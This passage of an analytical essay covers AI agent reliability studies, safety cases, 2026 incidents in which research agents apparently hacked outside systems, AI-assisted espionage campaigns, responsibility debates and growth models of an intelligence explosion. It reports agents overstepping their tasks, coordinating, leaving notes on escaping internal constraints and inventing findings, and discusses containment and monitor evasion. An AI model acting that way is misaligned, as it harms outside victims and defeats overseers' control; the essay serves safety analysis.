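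$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1 - 4\,s_i(1 - s_i)\bigr].$$ A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Take two invented agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in three out of five attempts at every task, so its consistency is 0.04. A company could give the first agent the 60 tasks it can do, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

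The researchers ran each task five times and found low consistency across all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but carried them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most models coped well with faults the researchers introduced, such as broken tools, but many had trouble when the same instruction was reworded.

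Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Some individual measures improved more, as recent models judged their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a high average. They also point out that a reliable agent may consistently pursue the wrong goal.

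The study supports the claim that greater capability doesn't automatically make models more reliable, but it provides little evidence about the July attacks. It covers two sets of tasks, with a single harness for each, and used another model to judge whether agents broke the rules. It also excludes deliberate attacks and questions of alignment. The tested models included Claude Opus 4.7, and the newest models' good record with airline customers evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a hacking exercise.

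### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the study, had already made a broader case for ordinary engineering. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. Such technologies transform society over decades, as people learn to use them and reorganise their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a sudden loss of control depends on a distinction between capability and power. A system may be very good at solving problems and still have little ability to change the world, because people decide what it can access. They expect organisations to grant that access gradually, as systems prove reliable in less important work. An AI that took its instructions literally enough to cause a disaster would fail at small jobs long before anyone put it in charge of something vital.

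Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of a system without understanding everything it does. Engineers already use audits, monitoring, least privilege, and automatic cut-offs such as household circuit breakers to limit machines they don't fully understand. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to become this kind of control. They take deception by models seriously but consider it an engineering problem that developers can study during training and throughout a system's use.

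They later clarified the scope of the claim. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. That November, they set out points of agreement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research quickly produces superintelligence. Both sides agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if people developed and deployed sufficiently strong general AI in the next few years, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

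So their confidence in ordinary methods depends partly on a forecast. Critics reply that a fast loop would not leave enough time for those methods. Anthropic's freeze in April took roughly a month. If a company produced a new generation every three months, a repair of that length would take up a third of the interval. If it produced one every two weeks, two more generations could arrive before the repair was finished.

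Narayanan and Kapoor answer that progress in the laboratory does not determine how quickly AI is adopted outside it. Developers still have to show that their systems work in real use, where experience accumulates slowly and mistakes can have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help with supervision, and a company that has built a more capable model can still decline to give it more access.

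The incidents of 2026 expose a weakness in this answer. An unreleased OpenAI research model attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had granted it access to the systems it entered, and it gained some power by exploiting other people's software. Gradual release offers little protection against a system that can do serious damage during testing, so the gradual approach would have to begin inside the laboratory.

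The companies then used ordinary methods and accepted delays, which gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. OpenAI slowed its scaling, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reported that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. OpenAI therefore had the time and money to respond. Engineering cannot determine whether a company would pause as readily when a rival was about to overtake it, because that depends on human decisions.

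OpenAI also expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models. That could help supervision keep pace with a faster loop. But the defence would then depend partly on systems with the same kinds of weakness, the sort of interaction between parts that worried Perrow.

### Safety cases

In several dangerous industries, a company has to explain in advance why it believes its system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both the development and the release of the most advanced AI models.

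A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent will damage an outside system. The developers could argue that the model rarely tries to leave its environment, that the environment contains it when it tries, and that monitoring stops any agent that gets out. They would then provide test results for each point and explain what could still go wrong.

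Some invented figures show what such an argument has to establish. Suppose an agent tries to leave in one run out of ten, the environment fails against one attempt in ten, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. The chance of an unnoticed escape is then

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

per run. That sounds small, but a company that launched 20,000 runs should expect about 20 unnoticed escapes. The one-in-ten figures for the environment and the monitoring must also hold for the particular agents that get that far. An agent skilled enough to find an unknown flaw in its environment may be better than average at avoiding the monitor too, and the true risk would then be higher.

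OpenAI, the company behind the Hugging Face attack, endorsed the approach on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

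OpenAI's technical proposals cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would review their training tasks for flaws, penalise attempts to exploit the tests, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning. Teams would use models from the training run to search for weaknesses in the run's containment, and would store records of the agents' activity where nobody could alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside the company or by the public.

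Other proposals concern the organisation, much as Leveson would recommend. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review each safety case, and that any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Developers would also record where they had used a model to generate data or grade other models, so they could undo its influence if it turned out to be misaligned.

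In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that implementing the whole list would be a vast improvement on current practice, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried about relying on lists of known risks, and wanted developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. That would be a valuable addition, because blocked attempts give developers information about the model that they would miss if they counted only cases of damage.

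Older industries have learned that safety cases can be flawed. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had a long service record, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. An AI company that writes and approves its own safety cases faces the same temptation, along with pressure to meet a release date.

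OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, stated that the company had added safety cases to its process and that the new requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to test containment against the abilities it has to contain.

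On 1 December, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each set capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor what the models do, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Altman and Brockman also argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They did not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

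## Misuse and human decisions as the explanation

Safety engineering works only if people choose to pay for it, and some people want AI systems to do harm. Two separate claims build on this. The first is that most of the harm comes from people who use AI maliciously. The second is that companies' choices cause the failures, and that talk of "rogue AI" hides who made those choices. The people involved differ in intent, since a criminal who uses Claude to steal data wants the theft to happen, while a manager who lets a risky test continue usually just wants the results.

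### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) describes the best-known case of malicious use. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

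Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. The company cites the pace and volume of requests as evidence but doesn't show how it calculated the percentage, which depends heavily on what one counts. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent only two to ten minutes reviewing the findings but decided whether the attack went ahead.

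Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a major discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

Some outside experts doubted the account. Anthropic had named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to check its story. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission. Dan Tentler, who founded a security firm, questioned whether attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. The doubts are reasonable, since nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used.

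### The threat report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a fuller account, including technical traces for several groups. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, chosen because they were notable rather than typical. Its main finding on hacking is that individuals and small groups can now run campaigns that used to require a skilled team. The approach used in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated.

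| Operators | Scale | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email taken from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records taken from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Many companies, and thousands of their business customers | Over a terabyte taken from one technology provider; access to airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records |
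| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data and citizens' records taken |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, the stated goal |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations | Access to at least 14; a search site exposing people linked to a political movement |

In the most automated operations, agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days. People still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

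The nine influence operations in the report mostly failed to find an audience. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but there was little sign that real people engaged with them. The operations that reached the most people used state broadcasters, which already had audiences.

On the public record, these campaigns did far more damage than the test incidents, which supports the claim about malicious use. But criminals stole data in bulk before they had AI, so only part of the damage is due to the models. Anthropic tries to judge how much speed and scale the AI added, but it has no similar group of attackers working without AI to compare against. It also sees only the misuse of its own models that it catches.

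### The objection about responsibility

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, states the claim about responsibility most strongly. In an interview publicised by the AI Now Institute, she said that OpenAI could have "perfectly prevented" the Hugging Face attack by following basic engineering practices. She argues that by attributing autonomy or intent to its models, the company avoids blame and makes its products look extremely powerful.

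Other critics have made similar points about the language. An August essay in Fortune (2026) observes that models are said to "go rogue", "escape" and "hallucinate", while another product would be said to malfunction. A commentary in Lawfare on OpenAI's first disclosure says that "the apology doubles as an advertisement", because it presents the breach as a result of the models' ability rather than negligence. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, argues that awe at the technology's power attracts funding even when it takes the form of fear.

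These critics identify a real conflict of interest, but a description that benefits a company can still be accurate. METR and Redwood Research, which had no product to advertise, also found that the agents had coordinated and recognised that the attack was outside their task.

### The decisions critics point to

Hutchins, another critic, said in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI had been "completely reckless". He objected that it had reduced the models' guardrails, run the models in badly isolated environments and not watched them closely enough to stop them. Reducing the guardrails is defensible on its own, because it is a normal part of such tests. But models with fewer guardrails need better containment, and OpenAI reduced the guardrails without making sure its other protections were adequate.

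All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by a contractor, Irregular. Hiring specialists to test for dangerous abilities is sensible, but Anthropic supplied the models and could have checked for itself whether the environment was online.

Complaints about late disclosure combine two failures: not noticing an incident and not reporting it. Anthropic took months to notice its first three incidents but published them within about a week of finding them. OpenAI waited weeks after recording the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government. Google announced in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May, according to Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026).

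A former OpenAI safety worker makes a more serious accusation in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*. The article says OpenAI failed to disclose another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked, and that it allegedly pressed employees to limit an investigation. OpenAI disputes that it pressed them.

Late disclosure of one incident can make the next more likely, though it can't cause the incident that was disclosed late. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly in July. If OpenAI had shared the warning signs it saw in May and June, Anthropic might have found its own open connections weeks earlier.

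Commercial pressure may explain why capable people made these choices. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026), written before the July attacks, argues that developers respond rationally to a system that rewards progress now and leaves the consequences for later. Each believes that a rival will build the technology if it doesn't. On this view, replacing a few managers would change little, and the remedy would be rules that bind every company. In the Los Angeles Times' *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that AI is a product and that governments can regulate it like any other.

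### Both claims against the incidents

Malicious use doesn't explain the 2026 test incidents, because no user asked for the harm. The testers had ordered attacks only on practice targets, and the model that broke into the Medicare portal had been asked only to research spending on medicines. Broadening "misuse" to include carelessly run tests would turn the misuse explanation into the claim about responsibility.

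The claim about responsibility is much better supported. People decided to reduce the safeguards, set impossible tasks and resume testing after warnings. It is less certain that basic practices would have fully prevented the Hugging Face attack, since the agents got out partly through software flaws that nobody knew about. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which an OpenAI employee tells TIME that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do" and Khlaaf calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure".

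If both are right, better patching would not have been enough. But OpenAI could have run the tests on computers with no physical link to other networks, or stopped testing when its monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such physical separation for some tests of automated research systems.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune in July 2026 that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still didn't know how to prevent one. This makes OpenAI's decision to run the tests harder to defend, because a company that expects a failure and doesn't know how to prevent it has a strong reason to keep the test small and closely watched.

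Although people are responsible for the conditions they chose, those conditions don't explain what the models did within them. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly overstepped, while five other models never did under similar conditions. This shows that models can behave very differently under similar conditions, but it doesn't prove that Mythos 5 had a worse disposition, because some of the other five may have been less capable.

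Common Dreams described OpenAI's models as essentially just doing their assignment. This fits their pursuit of a high score but not their written instructions, which allowed them to use only one named flaw. According to a Reuters report quoted in Platformer, one OpenAI agent also left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. A badly configured network could have let the agent write those notes, but it doesn't explain why the agent wrote them.

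Khlaaf says the models have no autonomy or intent, but one can hold OpenAI responsible without accepting that claim. The former safety worker in DT Next blames OpenAI for missing three alarms and also says the agents knew their behaviour was unsanctioned. Russell, too, wants AI regulated as a product while worrying about how the models behave.

California law separates the two questions in a similar way. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that under AB 316, a company sued over harm done by its AI can't argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. The company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. Criminal liability is harder to establish, because the main federal law against hacking requires intent or knowledge. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that courts have not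 yet fully tested how existing laws apply.

### What an obedient research workforce could do

Misuse and recursive self-improvement could together be dangerous even if no AI system malfunctions. Suppose a company or government automates its AI research, the research speeds up as the systems improve, and every resulting system does exactly what its operators ask. The operators would still control the systems, but they may have become far more powerful than everyone who was supposed to keep them in check.

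Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power, whether on a state, a company or a branch of government, depend on nobody being far ahead of everyone else in planning and acting. They describe several ways an intelligence explosion could change that. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals that saw this coming might threaten or attack that state first. People with secret or privileged access to the best systems could also undermine institutions from within, for example by using AI to persuade key decision-makers.

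In the longer term, automating government work could reduce the number of people needed to seize power. Today, someone who wants to rule illegally needs soldiers, officials and technicians to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, each with a 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance rises to $0.9^5$, or about 59%. Real people influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

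The same thing could happen inside an AI company. In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI industry employees signed a public letter calling for an option to manage the pace of development, according to the former safety worker in DT Next. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the industry's approach to safety. An automated workforce trained only to obey would not protest or resign, so replacing researchers with one would remove people who might object or alert the public.

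A system that helps its operators seize power is not misaligned in the sense used here, because it does what they intend. Making systems obey more reliably would therefore reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of this kind of misuse.

Chan and colleagues also describe possible limits on the concentration of power. AI could surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give institutions time to respond. Even generally superhuman systems would have to wait for physical experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval. Rivals might soon acquire similar technology, and advances that favour defence could make the world more stable.

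The spread of technology offers less protection when the self-improvement loop runs faster, because the same delay then leaves rivals further behind. Secrecy could widen the gap, because rivals can't easily copy a system they don't know about. The physical limits seem to protect better, at least against plans that require new weapons or factories, but they protect less against hacking or persuasion, which require neither.

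Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare safeguards in advance, because legal and institutional ones can take years to establish. They suggest using AI to strengthen checks between branches of government, publishing information about the systems that governments use, and giving citizens timely access to AI that can help them detect and contest abuse. They also warn that a government could abuse the power to slow AI research, for example by using badly designed rules to hold back every company except its favourite.

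They also propose requiring AI systems to follow the law, which would mean training them to refuse some of their operators' orders. This could preserve part of the protection that people provide today by refusing such orders. But whoever controls the training could remove the restriction, and a small group working in secret would have the opportunity and motive to do so. Outsiders would therefore need a way to verify how the most capable systems were trained, including those that a company or government used only internally.

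## Whether AI research feedback would accelerate or fade

When AI systems do the research, each improvement gives them more capacity for further research but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up if the extra capacity outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if it doesn't. Economists built a model of these two effects decades ago to study ordinary technologies. Much of the disagreement about a software-driven intelligence explosion is about which numbers to use in that model and what it leaves out.

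### The growth model

Chan and colleagues write the model as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, and $dA/dt$ is the pace at which it improves. $E$ is effective research labour, which means the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how good they are. The other two symbols describe the research itself:

- $\lambda$ is the payoff from extra labour. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace. It falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work.
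- $\beta$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of $A$ halves the percentage growth rate.

While people do the research, $E$ depends mostly on hiring. Full automation ties it to $A$. Suppose $A$ measures how efficiently a model runs. If researchers halve the computing power each copy needs, the same computers can run twice as many copies, so the workforce doubles along with $A$. In symbols, $E = kA$ for some constant $k$. Putting this into the equation and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

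$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}, \qquad c = k^{\lambda}.$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, continues at the same percentage rate if $r$ equals 1, and fades if $r$ is below 1.

The step $E = kA$ is a fairly safe assumption for gains in running efficiency, but much less safe for other gains. Better training methods produce a more capable model instead of more copies, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the relationship is proportional and call this assumption potentially questionable. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019,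 would arguably have little impact on the world. Ord calls the process in these mathematical models a "labour explosion". He also thinks the mathematical models may set a lower bound, because a company could always work on making its AI systems more intelligent when that was more useful than making them cheaper.

### Seventeen months or six and a half years

Chan and colleagues use $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research. When $A$ doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by $2^{1.40}$, or about 2.64, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by $2^{-1.01}$, or about 0.50. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

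For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements alone currently take to double training efficiency. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine,

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months.}$$

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

If $\lambda$ were instead 0.80, a value chosen only for illustration, and $\beta$ stayed at 1.01, $r$ would be 0.79. Each doubling would then take about 16% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take about 78 months.

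| | $\lambda = 1.40$ | Constant pace | $\lambda = 0.80$ (illustration) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 8.1 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 14.4 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 40.5 months | 78 months |

The lower value is plausible. Growth models usually assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, because adding researchers creates duplication. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. The historical data constrain the ratio $r$ more tightly than either of the two numbers in it, so the fair correction is to lower both. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $r$ unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is slower, but the conclusion fails only if the estimate of $r$ is too high.

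An intelligence explosion, in the sense of years of progress within months, could happen even if $r$ is below 1. Both calculations start from today's pace, but automation might first make research much faster in one jump. If that jump were tenfold, the nine doublings in the fading case, which represent more than three years of progress at today's rate, would take under eight months, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

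Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include such a jump and assume it would be between twofold and 32-fold. They put the chance that progress then accelerates at 60%. Their simulation gives about a 60% chance that three or more years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten or more would. These odds depend on the input ranges they chose, so they reflect careful opinion more than measurement.

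### What past research suggests about r

If software has improved at a steady rate, $r$ is roughly the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill used published papers as a stand-in for effort and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. They gave 90% probability to a range of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The corresponding ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both extended below 1. Taken at face value, the estimates favour acceleration but don't establish it.

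There are good reasons not to take these estimates of $r$ at face value. Counting only papers on language omits work in other fields that turned out to matter. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which were heavily inspired by computer vision research. A broader count could move $r$ either way, depending on whether the omitted effort grew faster or slower than the effort already counted.

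Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget after late 2022. The growth rates they use give an $r$ of about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI's work often draws on. Academic effort probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate.

The more worrying bias comes from the rapid growth in the computing power companies used over the years these estimates cover. Some software improvements bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers have a lot of compute. An analyst who credits the whole gain to software will overestimate what software could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

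A study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic progress in pretraining was 2.5x a year at the largest scale but only 1.5x at small scale. If the small-scale figure were the better guide to progress without new hardware, an estimate of $r$ based on the large-scale figure would fall by more than half, enough to bring any of the three central estimates below 1.

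That may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their companies kept buying more chips. A workforce with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods, and past data can't show how many of those exist. The published estimates also mostly ignore gains made after pretraining, and counting those gains would raise $r$.

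### Whether labour can replace compute

The equation has no separate term for the computers on which researchers test their ideas. This omission would hardly matter if a larger workforce could manage with the same number of computers by planning experiments better or running smaller ones. But if every new idea needs a large test run, 20 million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers.

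Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. Above 1, labour can stand in for compute fairly easily. Below 1, each needs the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case requires when compute is fixed:

- If $\sigma$ is above 1, acceleration needs $r$ above 1, as before.
- If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $r$ multiplied by labour's share of the research budget has to exceed 1.
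- If $\sigma$ is below 1, explosive growth needs a negative $\beta$, so that ideas get easier to find. An unchanged human staff could then set off an explosion as well, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The middle case is already demanding. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour accounts for only about a third of research spending, which would reduce each of their estimates by about two-thirds, to below 1.

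Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure $\sigma$ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so they could examine how far companies shifted from staff towards chips. They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which means companies can easily substitute compute for staff.

Their second version counted experiments instead of raw compute. An experiment close to the size of the newest model needs far more compute each year because the models grow. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the compute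 needed for the experiments and for the newest model in the same proportion.

So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, where experiments grow with the models, this means assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed. They warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did.

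I expect that whether the feedback accelerates or fades will depend on how well small experiments predict large ones. Developers already extrapolate from very small training runs for some purposes. If AI researchers became steadily better at this, each unit of compute would support more useful tests, and compute would limit progress less.

A bottleneck can also allow a large speed-up before it binds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which $\sigma$ is about 0.83, just below the threshold. Under it, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress at most about 30 times faster, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about twelve days. This limit drops quickly as $\sigma$ falls. If labour and compute have equal weight in the same formula, unlimited labour can at most double the pace at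 $\sigma = 0.5$ and cannot increase it at all at $\sigma = 0$.

Companies also keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues model an economic loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for the compute and data used to improve AI further. This loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, though a slower one, because data centres take time to build.

### Data, awkward tasks and long training runs

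Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In programming and AI research, training on attempts that a computer can check makes up for some of the shortage, but in biology the check may be a slow and expensive experiment. The feedback loop might therefore speed up AI research well before it does much for medicine.

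Tasks that are hard to automate could limit the overall speed of AI research, as Amdahl's law implies. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, producing "growth spurts" in which progress accelerates until the parts AI helps less become the main constraint. Further acceleration then depends largely on whether AI keeps taking over new tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by having better technology both make AI labour cheaper and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do, but it leaves out compute bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks would still need people.

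Adding labour is easier than saving time. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling already takes less than three months, which is how long a frontier training run can last. Developers can save time by improving a finished model instead of retraining it from scratch, or by training more efficiently to reach a given level of capability sooner, but it is unclear how far either method can go.

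### Growth without bound

If the shrinking doublings in the 17-month example continued forever, they would take only 19 months in total, and software quality in the model would then be infinite. Mathematicians call this a *singularity*. Researchers generally treat it as a sign that the model must break down earlier, but Ord shows that a singularity is also much harder to reach than the equation implies.

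The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in steps. Each system helps build a better one, which then starts work on the next. Ord calls the time each step takes the *generation time*. He proves that growth can become unbounded in finite time only if both the improvements add up without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total.

Ord takes a simple case from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and then, running twice as fast, do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that period. If each improvement took at least some minimum time, even a minute, only finitely many would fit, and there would be no singularity however large each improvement was.

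If each generation is shorter than the last, the total time is finite only if the lengths shrink towards zero fast enough. If the generations last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. If the $n$th generation lasts $1/n^{1.01}$ years, the total is finite.

Ord combines these two schedules with very different improvements. In the first process, generation $n$ lasts $1/n$ years and each generation multiplies capability $A$ by $2^A$, but there is no singularity. In the second, generation $n$ lasts $1/n^{1.01}$ years, and there is a singularity even though generation $n$ adds only $1/n$ to capability.

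This distinction may matter little in practice. If both processes start at 1, then after four generations, or a little over two years, the first has reached a number with 620 digits. The second has reached about 3, and its singularity arrives after roughly a century. A proof that AI progress can't become infinite would therefore not rule out growth as fast as the first process.

The same holds in a less extreme case. If every generation takes three months and successive generations improve efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, efficiency rises 1,024-fold in a year even though the generation time never changes.

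Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation cuts the generation time from human to machine speed, then continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and finally level off as the systems approach some limit. The first phase alone could be enough for AI to outpace oversight.

### How strong the feedback is today

The ratio $r$ describes what would happen after full automation. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, released in July 2026 and revised in September, asks whether the present, partly automated loop can already sustain an acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

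$$\underbrace{\text{return to research}}_{\approx\,1} \times \underbrace{\text{effect of capability on research effort}}_{\text{almost unknown}} \times \underbrace{\text{effect of algorithms on capability}}_{\approx\,6.5} > 1.$$

The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They take both to triple each year, which gives a ratio of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The 6.5 means that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

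With a return of 1, the loop sustains an acceleration if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point, counting growth as continuous. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this is happening by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. That works out to about 9% per point, so the feedback falls short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point even lower.

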